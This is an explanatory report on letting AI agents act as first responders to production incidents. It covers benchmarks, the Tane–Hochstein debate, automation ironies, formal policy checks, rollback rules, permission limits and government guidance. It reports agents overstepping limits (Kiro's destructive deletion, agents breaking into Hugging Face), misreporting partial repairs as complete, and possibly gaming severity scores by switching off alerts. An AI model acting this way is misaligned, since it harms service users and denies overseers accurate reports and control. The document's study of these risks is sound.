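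So an agent that fails 40 per cent of the time can still be useful. But if it once causes a 13-hour interruption, as Kiro reportedly did, that year's downtime rises to about 18 hours and the service misses its target by a wide margin. Because the agent saves 7 minutes per incident, it reduces total downtime only if it causes such an interruption less than once in about 111 incidents.

Showing that an agent is this safe takes many trials. A test would need roughly 330 independent trials without such a mistake to rule out a true rate of 1 in 111 with 95 per cent confidence, because an agent with that rate would still get through them all about 5 per cent of the time. Incident-Arena ran most models 300 times, but on only 20 tasks, so the runs are not independent. Its pass rate also does not distinguish between leaving the fault in place and damaging something else.

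The example also assumes that the agent detects its own failures. If it declares a partial repair complete, as agents did in most such runs in Incident-Arena, the engineers learn of the remaining fault later, so the 20 minutes start late. Handing over also works only if the agent has left the system in a state the engineers can understand.

### What the tests cannot show

The test systems are small, documented and known to their builders, whereas nobody understands all of a large production system. The largest application in SREGym has about 40 services, while Clark and colleagues note that companies such as Uber, Netflix and Meta commonly run thousands. Several of the applications are public, so a model may have seen their code during training. The researchers chose each fault and confirmed that the test could detect it. For Incident-Arena, they also confirmed that a known repair would work.

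A researcher can only inject a fault that somebody has thought of. Nobody at Knight Capital expected Power Peg to run again, and L3Harris said years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility between its routers. Tests with overlapping faults come closer to such unexpected failures, because the combinations can have effects that nobody planned. Tian and colleagues measured which services each fault could affect on its own, so they may not know all the effects of combining them.

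Facebook's engineers lost their repair tools in 2021, but none of the three main papers describes a task in which the agent loses access to its commands or its connection to the language model. The tests also don't reproduce the way responsibility for the FAA's network is divided.

Incident-Arena counts switching off the traffic as an improper shortcut. This makes sense for a chat service, where users want their messages to arrive. But an agent trained or chosen for high scores on such tests might keep a service running when an experienced operator would stop it, as the FAA stopped departures before it knew the cause.

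The tests may also underrate agents in some respects. An agent usually starts without experience of the system, whereas an engineer may have worked on it for years. A company could give its agent records of past incidents and access to colleagues who know the system's history, which would help most with faults that resemble earlier ones. Clark and colleagues regard a high score on their test as necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production.

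## The proposal to make AI agents the first responders to failures

Companies that run online services keep an engineer "on call", ready to respond to automatic alerts at any hour. In August 2026 the software developer Boris Tane proposed in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that AI agents should take over this duty and call a person only when they encounter something new. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who specialises in reliability, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many failures well but eventually to make a bad one much worse.

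### What Tane proposes

Tane argues that companies designed on-call work around a shortage of human attention. Waking an engineer is disruptive, so teams set their alerts to ignore small changes and compress millions of measurements into a few graphs. Many alerts still turn out to be harmless. He also thinks agents write most of the code, so production changes faster than people can investigate what breaks.

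Under Tane's proposal, an agent receives every alert. It closes false alarms and records why, and it investigates real faults by testing several explanations in parallel. It repairs what it can. If a failure is "genuinely novel", it calls an engineer and hands over the evidence. Since agents can handle many more alerts than engineers can, Tane wants far more of them, for example when response times creep up by 3 per cent. The agent would also examine every change before release, using live measurements to check whether the change could do harm.

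Tane doesn't specify which repairs the agent could make without a person's approval. He writes that the only valid result of an investigation is a change to the code, which the agent submits as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before accepting. Under that rule a person would approve each repair, but his diagram of the process also allows "automation" in place of a pull request.

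Tane advises teams to start cautiously, by picking the alert that everyone dismisses without reading and giving an agent read access to the relevant logs and measurements. For two weeks, the engineers count how often they conclude anything that the agent did not. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on the same premise, so he has a financial interest in teams taking this advice.

### The case for letting agents go first

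Human responders also work from partial knowledge, and an agent can read far more code and logs than any engineer has time for.

Several earlier outages came with warnings that nobody followed up, such as Knight's 97 e-mails, the zero usage reported for Google's login service and the isolated server failures at Microsoft. These warnings were all in data that a program could read, but each was weak enough that a busy person might reasonably ignore it. Tane's proposal to investigate many more weak signals is aimed at this problem.

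Constant alerts also wear people out. Google's reliability teams try to limit on-call work to a quarter of each engineer's time to prevent burnout, according to LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026). Even if an agent did nothing but correctly dismiss false alarms, engineers would sleep more and have more time for difficult failures.

Agents can also start quickly. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses its model, Claude, as first responder when the system that tests and releases its code breaks down. Half of Claude's first analyses arrive within about 14 minutes, and the quickest have identified the cause in 4 minutes or less. Anthropic, which sells Claude, doesn't report how often the first analysis was right.

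### Ashby's law and Hochstein's objection

Hochstein's objection starts from a principle that partly supports Tane, the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. The law relates the number of different things a controller can do to the number of different disturbances it can handle. Hochstein (2020), in *There is no escape from Ashby’s Law*, explains it with a broomstick balanced on a hand. A hand that moves only forwards and backwards cannot keep the broomstick upright, because it can also fall sideways.

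Suppose a service can fail in ten ways, each needing a different repair. A script with three repairs can fix at most three of the failures, however well it is written. An agent that can combine any available commands might fix all ten, but it could still choose the wrong repair. For this reason, *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) describes Ashby's law as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a system to be effective.

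Hochstein regards on-call work as control in Ashby's sense, so an agent that can handle many kinds of failure must be complex. He considers AI agents the most complex software people have ever built, and complex software is hard to predict. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, pursuing their goals in a way nobody would have expected of a human colleague. He thinks more capable models will be even harder to predict.

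He then imagines a team that adopts Tane's proposal. Its agents must be allowed to act without approval, and they repair many failures successfully. Eventually they meet a failure they cannot repair. Tane expects them to call a person at this point, but Hochstein worries that they will attempt a repair and make the failure worse. In that case, people join only after several attempts. They then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have changed. They may even have to work against agents that are still making changes.

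### Which steps need evidence

A more complex system is not necessarily more dangerous, as Hochstein himself had shown that January. *Ashby taught us we have to fight fire with fire* (Hochstein, 2026) compares the Sopwith Camel, a First World War fighter plane, with the Boeing 787 Dreamliner. The Camel was far simpler, yet almost as many of its pilots died in training as in combat. Much of the Dreamliner's complexity makes it safer, although it also led to electrical fires, a danger Camel pilots did not face. Whether agents prevent more failures than they cause therefore has to be measured.

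Hochstein links his warning to a conjecture he published earlier. *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Hochstein, 2017) proposes that once a system is fairly reliable, most major incidents involve either a person's attempt to fix something minor or a subsystem meant to improve reliability. He gives three Amazon outages as examples. In 2012 a program that monitored the health of storage servers leaked memory, in 2015 healthy servers took themselves out of service, and in 2017 an engineer was investigating a slow billing system. The Amazon and Microsoft outages of 2025 and 2026 also fit the pattern. But a reliable system contains many subsystems meant to improve reliability, so they would turn up in many incidents even if they prevented far more than they caused. The conjecture also counts against human responders, because it covers their attempts to fix minor problems.

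The disagreement depends most on whether an agent can tell that a failure is beyond its ability to fix. A new failure often looks like a familiar one, and an agent that confuses the two has no reason to call a person for help. In one test, agents blamed a faulty disk's errors on the application or its users.

An agent can have a good overall record and still mistake new kinds of failure for familiar ones. Suppose a service has 1,000 alerts a year, of which 20 come from new kinds of failure. An agent handles the other 980 correctly but mistakes 5 of the 20 for familiar faults. It is right 99.5 per cent of the time, but its five errors are in the cases most likely to become serious. A two-week trial covering every alert would include fewer than one of those 20 on average, and if they arrive at random, there is a 46 per cent chance that it would include none. Tane's trial would reveal even less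 about new kinds of failure because it covers only one alert, which is nearly always harmless.

There is some evidence that agents persist with bad repairs. In tests, they often declared a partial repair complete, and some left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. These tests reward repairs, though, so agents told to ask for help when in doubt might do better. *AI in SRE*, by Google's reliability engineers, lists among the challenges the risk that AI systems reacting to anomalies will amplify a problem or trigger a cascading failure.

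People would probably find the combined failure harder to understand, but human responders also leave confusing changes behind, as Knight's engineers did. A company can record every command an agent runs, whereas people under pressure forget what they did. But the record takes time to read and doesn't show which commands made the failure worse.

Tane's best reply to Hochstein is that the agent would only propose changes, as pull requests, so it couldn't make a failure worse until a person accepted one. That would prevent the runaway repairs Hochstein describes. This works for faults in the code that can wait for a review. In several large outages, however, engineers first had to take other actions, such as restarting machines and switching off automatic failover at Amazon, or going to the data centres at Facebook. If the agent may take such actions alone, Hochstein's objection applies again.

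Tane could also point out that agents differ from the software Hochstein had in mind in 2020, when he argued that people are the last resort because, unlike software, they can revise their model of a system during an incident. Agents can now do this to some extent. The agent that debugged a live database, for example, often abandoned a wrong explanation before it found the right one.

A single agent may also get stuck on one explanation. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, Hochstein thinks that responding to incidents will therefore always take several agents or people, who need a shared understanding of what each of them believes and has changed. He found no product meant to maintain that understanding.

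### Bainbridge's ironies

Both Tane and Hochstein assume that a capable engineer will be available when the agent cannot fix a failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this may not be so in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examined people who supervised automatic industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is usually the hardest part. By removing the routine work, they also remove the practice that prepared the operator for the hard tasks.

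She distinguished several things that an operator loses. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the plant swing back and forth. Operators learn how the plant behaves through use and feedback, and they recall this knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an engineer who joins after an agent has failed has no time to do this.

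Watching the automation is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. She also writes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, since a person then has no good basis for judging those decisions.

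Tane's engineer, who approves or rejects an agent's repairs, is in a similar position. The evidence attached to a pull request helps, but the agent selected it. If the agent has settled on the wrong cause, the evidence may all support it. To notice what is missing, the engineer needs experience investigating such failures, but under the proposal the agent does most of the investigating.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. An AI agent could do this by clearing the same small fault every night, unless somebody reads its reports and asks why the fault keeps returning.

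She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies for solving problems, not fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators intervene so rarely. An on-call team could likewise practise by handling some incidents without the agent, but it would have to accept slower repairs.

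Her argument about diagnosis applies well to software, but the part about manual skill matters less because running software needs less of it than running a chemical plant. Software engineers also used to learn about a system by writing it. If Tane is right that agents now write most of the code, engineers are losing that practice too.

### Skills and unwritten knowledge

Engineers who work with agents have begun to report the problem Bainbridge described. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London, Palcuie discussed how to use AI for incidents without eroding human expertise. He works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, and when Claude goes down he has to repair it without Claude's help. Claude is another repair tool that depends on the system it repairs, and an engineer who relied on it would be least prepared when it was unavailable.

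According to a summary of The Register's *Fixing Claude with Claude*, Alex Palcuie warned that relying on AI may weaken engineers' skills, and said companies should keep training people. He praised Claude's ability to search logs, and said it had exposed a case of fraud that people would have missed. But he said it repeatedly mistook correlation for causation, and once diagnosed a capacity shortage when the real fault was a broken cache. His criticism is somewhat more credible because his employer sells the model.

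In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth (2026) asks whether engineers get worse at the 5 per cent of incidents that matter most if AI handles the other 95. Her title claims that this is already happening, whereas Palcuie warns only of what may happen. Neither shows how fast on-call engineers lose their skills. A company could measure this by giving them practice incidents before and after it adopts an agent.

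Companies also lose knowledge when people leave. During a run of outages in the week before Thanksgiving, a writer at Rands in Repose, a blog on managing engineers, wrote that layoffs inspired by AI had removed people who "just know how it works and never bothered to write it down". He was certain of this but gave no figures, and he noted that online services make many complex changes in the weeks before the Black Friday sales. Some Amazon developers made a similar complaint about job cuts.

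The loss would affect agents as well as the remaining engineers, because an agent cannot use knowledge that nobody wrote down. Palcuie found that Claude lacked this kind of knowledge of long-running systems. Agents may help preserve it, however. At Anthropic, Claude keeps a file of the cause, repair and any surprises from each incident, and reads it at the start of the next investigation. An engineer also worked through one incident with Claude and had it turn his method into a 617-line guide. The method came from his experience, so a company that stops training engineers would eventually have nobody to supply new methods.

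### How far delegation had gone by December 2026

Vendors say their agents already repair systems alone. Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of Komodor, which sells such agents, says they solve "something like 30% of the cases" on their own and only inform a person afterwards, according to TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*. The article links this work to routine repairs such as restarts and rollbacks. It does not give the number of cases or the share of repairs that lasted, which matters because nearly half the apparent repairs in one test failed a safety check. Shwartz also acknowledges that models sometimes fail or invent things when his company gives them more data.

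On 2 December, NeuBird AI presented a product that makes an agent the incident commander, the role that directs everyone else's work during a failure. The company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said the agent can cut the time to roll out a security patch from a week to seconds, subject to customers' approval (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). A person can't review a patch in seconds, so the figure must either leave out the approval or assume an automatic one. He made the claim in an interview that was part of a broadcaster's paid partnership with a conference. A month earlier, Honeycomb (2026) had announced agents that act only within limits set by the customer.

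Anthropic's account is more specific about who does what. Claude investigates failures and sends most of its repairs to the on-call engineer as pull requests. The engineer also built a separate agent that runs with his permissions, gradually turns on new features, and turns them back off if it detects trouble. The company thus lets an agent act alone on one narrow, easily reversed kind of change. The incidents Claude responds to also occur in the system that tests and releases code, where a failure mainly delays Anthropic's engineers.

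The software company Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026). Of these, 62 per cent frequently used agents to find out why a system had broken, but more than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right. Many said recovery had become quicker, while 14 per cent said it had become slower.

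Companies are more reluctant to let agents act. In another survey, 90 per cent of respondents wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 per cent said their organisation hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) adds that companies had automated only 19 per cent of their IT operations. That figure presumably includes ordinary scripts, so the agents' share would be smaller. The survey came from Riverbed, another vendor (Kobie, *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, 2026). Technical specialists were more sceptical than their managers.

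The monitoring company Dynatrace commissioned a survey of 919 managers at large firms, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026. ITmedia's *実運用へ広がるAI活用、「SRE」にも変化* reports that AI had largely met expectations for reliability and developers' productivity but had disappointed on repair times and costs. Newer models may have changed this.

All three companies behind these surveys sell products for monitoring or managing IT systems, so they have an interest in reporting both that customers use AI and that customers cannot supervise it properly. Still, the surveys agree with Anthropic's account that agents commonly diagnose failures while people usually decide on the repair. None of them measures how many repairs agents make in production without approval, or how many of those go wrong. Any such record would also be short, because the move from chatting with a model to using agents has taken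 place over only a few months, according to Zelesko in Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*.

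## Checking, limiting and undoing what an agent does

An engineer may be able to judge whether an agent's repair is acceptable without knowing whether its diagnosis is right. Delegating work to agents could therefore be safe even if nobody understands the whole system, as long as the company can check each change beforehand, limit the damage it can do, or reverse it afterwards. Companies already use all three methods on changes that people make. Each method requires some knowledge of the system, but far less than a full understanding.

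### Proving what an access rule allows

Unlike a test, a proof covers every case. Proofs are practical for things that follow exact rules, such as access policies. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain users certain actions on certain files or machines, sometimes under conditions. AWS grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an AWS program that translates access policies into logical formulas. Zelkova passes the formulas to solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

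Their example is a university folder containing an exam. Under one policy, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read both the exam and the answers. Suppose an agent replaces this with a shorter policy that lets everyone read the whole folder, except that students cannot read the answers. For a person p who wants to read a file r, the two policies are:

- Old: (p = student and r = exam) or (p = assistant and (r = exam or r = answers))
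- New: r is in the folder and not (p = student and r = answers)

To find out whether the new policy allows any request that the old one did not, the solver looks for a p and an r that make "New and not Old" true. With three kinds of people and three files, the comparison fits in a table:

| Person | Exam | Answers | Class list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Both policies allow | Neither allows | Only the new one allows |
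| Assistant | Both allow | Both allow | Only the new one allows |
| Anyone else | Only the new one allows | Only the new one allows | Only the new one allows |

The new policy adds five permissions, one of which lets strangers read the answers. Nobody loses access, which also needs checking because lost access can cause outages. A person could check the nine combinations here by hand, but real policies contain patterns that match any name, so the possible requests are practically endless. The solver works on the formulas instead of trying requests one by one, so its result also covers files that nobody has created yet.

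In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99 per cent within 160 milliseconds, so a company could run such a check on every change an agent proposes. It occasionally returns "unknown" because the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle. If the proposed change is a repair, the company then has to choose between delaying it and accepting it without proof.

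### Proving where network traffic can go

Batfish does similar work for networks. It reads the settings of all the routers, calculates which routes they would choose, and checks where traffic could go, so operators can check the effects of a change before they make it. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the paper that introduced Batfish, reports that the tool found many violations of three desirable properties in two large university networks. The operators confirmed that most were mistakes and fixed several within a day.

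In *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report that later techniques made Batfish about a thousand times faster. It can now analyse networks of thousands of devices within minutes. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* describes a related tool that Amazon has built for networks inside its own cloud.

A tool of this kind could probably have predicted that the command Facebook ran in 2021 would disconnect its data centres. But a checker can have hidden defects too, as Facebook's audit tool did, and engineers who trust one may check their own commands less carefully.

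### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to what is in the model. A model of router settings does not include a faulty fibre line in Arkansas or how two products from different decades interact.

These checks usually leave out timing and load as well. Checking each address plan would not have revealed the race condition at AWS, and checking settings would not have revealed the defect in Microsoft's July fix. Engineers can use other formal methods to check the order of a program's steps, but somebody has to write a model of those steps and update it whenever the program changes.

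People also have to decide what to prove. Comparing a new policy with the old one avoids part of this work, but it treats the old policy as the standard. The permissions Kiro used were already too broad before it deleted anything, so comparing policies would not have revealed the problem.

Stating a property precisely can be hard. For example, AWS had to define "public" before it could warn customers about public files. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS looks for access beyond a limited set of trusted accounts, networks and users. The definition had to handle network addresses specially, because treating each one as a separate trusted party could make a policy look public.

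Few customers have the skills to write such definitions, according to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*. The paper describes an AWS service that instead finds properties of a customer's policies and asks the customer which ones they intended. A company could let an agent answer, but the agent would then be setting the standard for its own changes.

### The rollback rule in Stratus

Some repairs are hard to judge in advance, so an agent may have to try one and see. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, propose a rule for doing this safely. Stratus, which also took part in the SREGym tests, consists of four agents that detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo repairs that go wrong. It measures the severity of a system's state s as

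μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, such as a maximum response time, and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity.

The repair agent records the current state, then runs up to 20 commands. If the system hasn't crashed and the severity μ is no higher than before the repair, Stratus keeps the repair. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues prove that severity, measured between repairs, never rises above its level when Stratus detected the failure. This holds because reading logs doesn't change the system, Stratus keeps only repairs that don't raise the severity, and an undo restores the earlier state.

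The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Undoing restores the earlier state exactly.
- No repair exceeds the limit on commands.

Stratus satisfies the second requirement by rejecting any command that has no matching undo, or changing it into one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Kubernetes makes undoing changes easier because operators give it a description of the state they want, and Stratus can save the old description and reapply it.

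The weights affect which repairs Stratus keeps. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, a system with four alerts, two broken commitments and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. A repair that clears three alerts but breaks another commitment leaves the severity at 1 + 9 + 2 = 12, so Stratus keeps it. Stratus also keeps changes that have no immediate effect. It would have kept Microsoft's July fix, which caused no visible trouble for months.

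A larger gap is that the proof covers only Stratus's own actions. During a cascading failure, severity can rise while the agents are still reading logs. Stratus can prevent two of its own agents from making changes at once, but a traffic manager, a health checker or an engineer can still make changes during a repair. The undo may then restore settings that no longer suit the system.

The proof also does not cover damage done during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call these intermediate states hidden because the other agents do not see them, but users would experience them.

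### How well undoing worked

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 13 repair problems from the test suite AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. They also tested versions without some of its abilities:

| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undoing | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| A single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

In AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless Stratus first undid the failed attempt, because failed repairs left the system harder to fix. In ITBench, undoing made no difference to the success rate, mainly because many of the problems could be passed just by restarting.

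The AIOpsLab result comes from few problems and a lenient test. Fu and colleagues point out that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, so it could accept a repair that fails at the next restart. However, Chen and colleagues examined the successful repairs and concluded that each had removed the cause or the trigger. Repeated attempts also took time. Stratus averaged about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under 4 minutes for the next most successful agent.

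Stratus had the highest repair rate in SREGym when there was no background noise. Clark and colleagues credit this to its ability to undo and retry. With noise, it fell behind Claude Code, possibly because an unrelated alert can make a good repair look like a bad one.

Other researchers have begun to measure recovery separately from task success, as in *UndoBench* (2026). A November review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), lists rolling back agents' actions among recommended practices, but finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

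### Actions that nobody can undo

Restoring the old settings does not reverse every consequence of an action:

| Action | What remains after an attempted undo |
|---|---|
| Deleting backups | The copy needed for the recovery is gone |
| Sending an e-mail or a public warning | People may have read it and acted on it |
| Trading shares or making a payment | The other party has the shares or the money, and buying back may cost more |
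| Exposing a secret key or private data | Someone may have copied it |
| Changing the format of a live database | Restoring the old copy erases whatever users have entered since |
| Switching off a pump or a power supply | Equipment or people may already have come to harm |

A company can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. It can keep deleted data for 30 days, for example, or hold outgoing messages for a few minutes. The retained data takes up storage, and an intruder could steal it.

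Undoing a change also requires access to the system. Facebook's engineers could not send a correcting command over a network that was down. Some routers avoid this problem by reversing a change automatically unless an engineer confirms it within a few minutes. This would have helped Facebook only if its command was a change that routers can reverse this way, and the company has not said whether it was.

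Even a successful undo may come too late to end an outage, as it did when AWS restored DynamoDB's address.

### Narrow permissions

A company that cannot predict or reverse an agent's mistake can still limit the damage. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes giving a repair agent only seven kinds of action. A small separate program checks every plan before it runs and returns the reason for any rejection, and the agent may try up to three times. The company then does not have to trust the agent, because the agent cannot express any other action.

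Ashby's law implies that an agent limited to seven kinds of action can fix only the failures those actions address. Even a modest permitted action, such as restarting servers, can be the wrong one. At Microsoft, restarted servers failed again under the traffic that had been waiting for them.

*AOI* (2026) divides the work among three roles. One observes and cannot run commands, another investigates but cannot change anything, and the third carries out actions from an approved list. The paper criticises Stratus for tying reasoning too closely to execution. Stratus gives its detection and diagnosis agents read-only access, but one agent both plans and runs the repair. Separating those jobs should make a hasty command less likely, though it would not help if all the roles relied on the same wrong diagnosis.

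Limits on an agent may work better when built into the system it manages than into its tools. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), agents configured a network that several customers shared. Simpler, more structured commands made the agents more reliable but did not change how often they damaged anything else. The network limited the harm by keeping each customer's routes separate. The study was a small pilot, with 4 to 20 runs per condition.

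Somebody also has to work out which permissions an agent needs. An agent with too few will keep calling people for ordinary repairs, and emergencies often require unusual ones, such as permission to switch off automatic failover. Reusing the engineer's permissions, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro, avoids this work but gives the agent access that its task may not need.

### Approval, staged rollout and limits on speed

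Reviewing an agent's actions takes time, and people may approve them without a real review. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day, and one of the proposed actions would do serious harm. At ten minutes each, careful reviews would take 33 hours, more than four people could do in a working day. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 199 times out of 200, and might not notice a problem for months if most harmful actions had delayed effects. Many programmers in the earlier survey did not always check AI-written code, which suggests that this is a realistic worry. Asking for approval only before destructive actions leaves time to review them properly, but the company then needs to know which actions are destructive, and the same action, such as deleting an environment, can be routine in a test copy but disastrous in production.

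A staged rollout also takes time, and a small early stage may reveal little. If a change makes one machine in a thousand fail each day, a one-day trial on 100 machines has less than a 10 per cent chance of showing it. On 50,000 machines, it would cause about 50 failures a day. Longer and larger trials help, but an urgent security patch may not be able to wait for them. Even a long rollout can miss a defect, as Microsoft's did over several weeks.

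A limit on the rate of change gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also slows large repairs. If an agent may restart no more than 20 of a gateway's 1,000 servers in an hour, restarting all of them would take 50 hours, longer than the Microsoft outage lasted. The company could let a person raise the limit in an emergency, but reaching that person would take time. The limit also has to cover all agents together, because ten agents that each restart 20 servers would restart 200 in an hour.

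### Official guidance

In December 2025 CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the US and five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. The guidance advises operators to understand AI, decide whether they need it at all, set rules for governing and testing it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

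The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. By safety, they mean the physical safety of people and property. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They say operators should test AI outside production first and be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also prefer sending data out of the control network to giving an AI system permanent access to the network. In their power equipment example, an AI system predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and people decide on the maintenance.

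The document also warns of the dangers that Perrow and Bainbridge described: AI adds complexity, can couple actions more tightly and so make cascading failures more likely, and can erode the skills staff need when the AI fails. Its main remedy is human oversight, which it says should help keep staff in practice. Bainbridge's work suggests that oversight would preserve those skills only if staff did more than watch a screen.

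The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026, written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reports that it tells organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends human approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as for system resets or the deletion of critical records, and "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

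In August, after an incident involving AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find loopholes that let them achieve a goal in a way the user did not intend. Under a rule such as the one in Stratus, an agent could switch off alerts to lower a severity score that counts them, unless its permissions prevent this.

All of this is advice. The December document states that every action under it is voluntary, and that it does not create requirements or override existing law. Binding rules can still apply to the service an agent operates. For example, a broker that let an AI agent send orders would presumably have to follow the rule that the SEC penalised Knight for breaking.

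### Would these methods have stopped the earlier failures?

JPMorgan and the NSA have not published enough about their outages to judge. For the other main cases, the answers are:

| Failure | Checking | Undoing | Limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Yes, by comparing the files on the eight servers | No, the trades were real and the rollback spread the fault | Largely, if an enforced limit had halted trading |
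| Google login, 2020 | Only if someone had thought to compare reported usage with traffic | It ended the outage quickly | Probably, with a cap on how far a program can cut a quota |
| Microsoft login, 2021 | Yes, by counting recent tokens before removing a key | Partly, but some services recovered many hours later | Partly, if only a few services had received the new key list first |
| Facebook, 2021 | Yes, if the audit tool had worked | Not remotely, because the network was down | Yes, if one command could not disconnect every site |
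| Forged Microsoft logins, 2023 | Partly, by testing whether a personal key opened business mailboxes | No, the intruders had copied the e-mails | Partly, with keys that each covered fewer accounts |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Yes, by rejecting a policy with blank fields | Too late, because the policy spread within seconds | Yes, by releasing data in stages as well as code |
| AWS, October 2025 | Yes, by checking the plan's age at the moment of writing | Only the original fault | It would have reduced the later damage |
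| Kiro, December 2025 | Only if someone had stated that the role must not delete production | Slowly, since the interruption lasted 13 hours | Yes, with narrower permissions or a careful second approval |
| Amazon's shop, 2 March 2026 | Perhaps, if a reviewer knew the wiki was outdated | Unknown | Not by restricting the AI tool, because a person made the change |
| Grigorev's website | Yes, if he had reviewed a list of what the agent would delete | Yes, but only with help from AWS | Yes, by requiring approval for deletions |
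| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Probably not, because the defect depended on load and hardware | Slowly, because the change was months old | Probably, with a cap on rerouted traffic |
| FAA, November 2026 | Probably not, because nobody knew of the incompatibility | Partly, once L3Harris had found the two sites | Probably, if the network had capped connection attempts |

These answers benefit from hindsight. Many of the checks look for one particular mistake, and before the failure nobody had a reason to choose those checks over thousands of others. Undoing an action could shorten a failure but not prevent it, because it starts only after something has gone wrong.

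Several of the limits would have required less foresight. Knight did not need to know about Power Peg to decide how large a position it could afford, and Facebook did not need to know about the bug in its audit tool to decide that no single command should disconnect every data centre. Each company only needed to know how much loss it could accept. This is the best support for the claim that delegation can be safe even when no one fully understands the system.

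Knight had set a limit on its account, but the limit was not connected to the program that sent the orders. A limit on an agent also does nothing about defects that other people and programs have already put into the system, and it can do harm in a situation its designers did not expect. A cap on rerouting might have saved Microsoft's gateway in November, but if a data centre lost power on an ordinary day, the same cap could turn away users the other data centres had room to serve.
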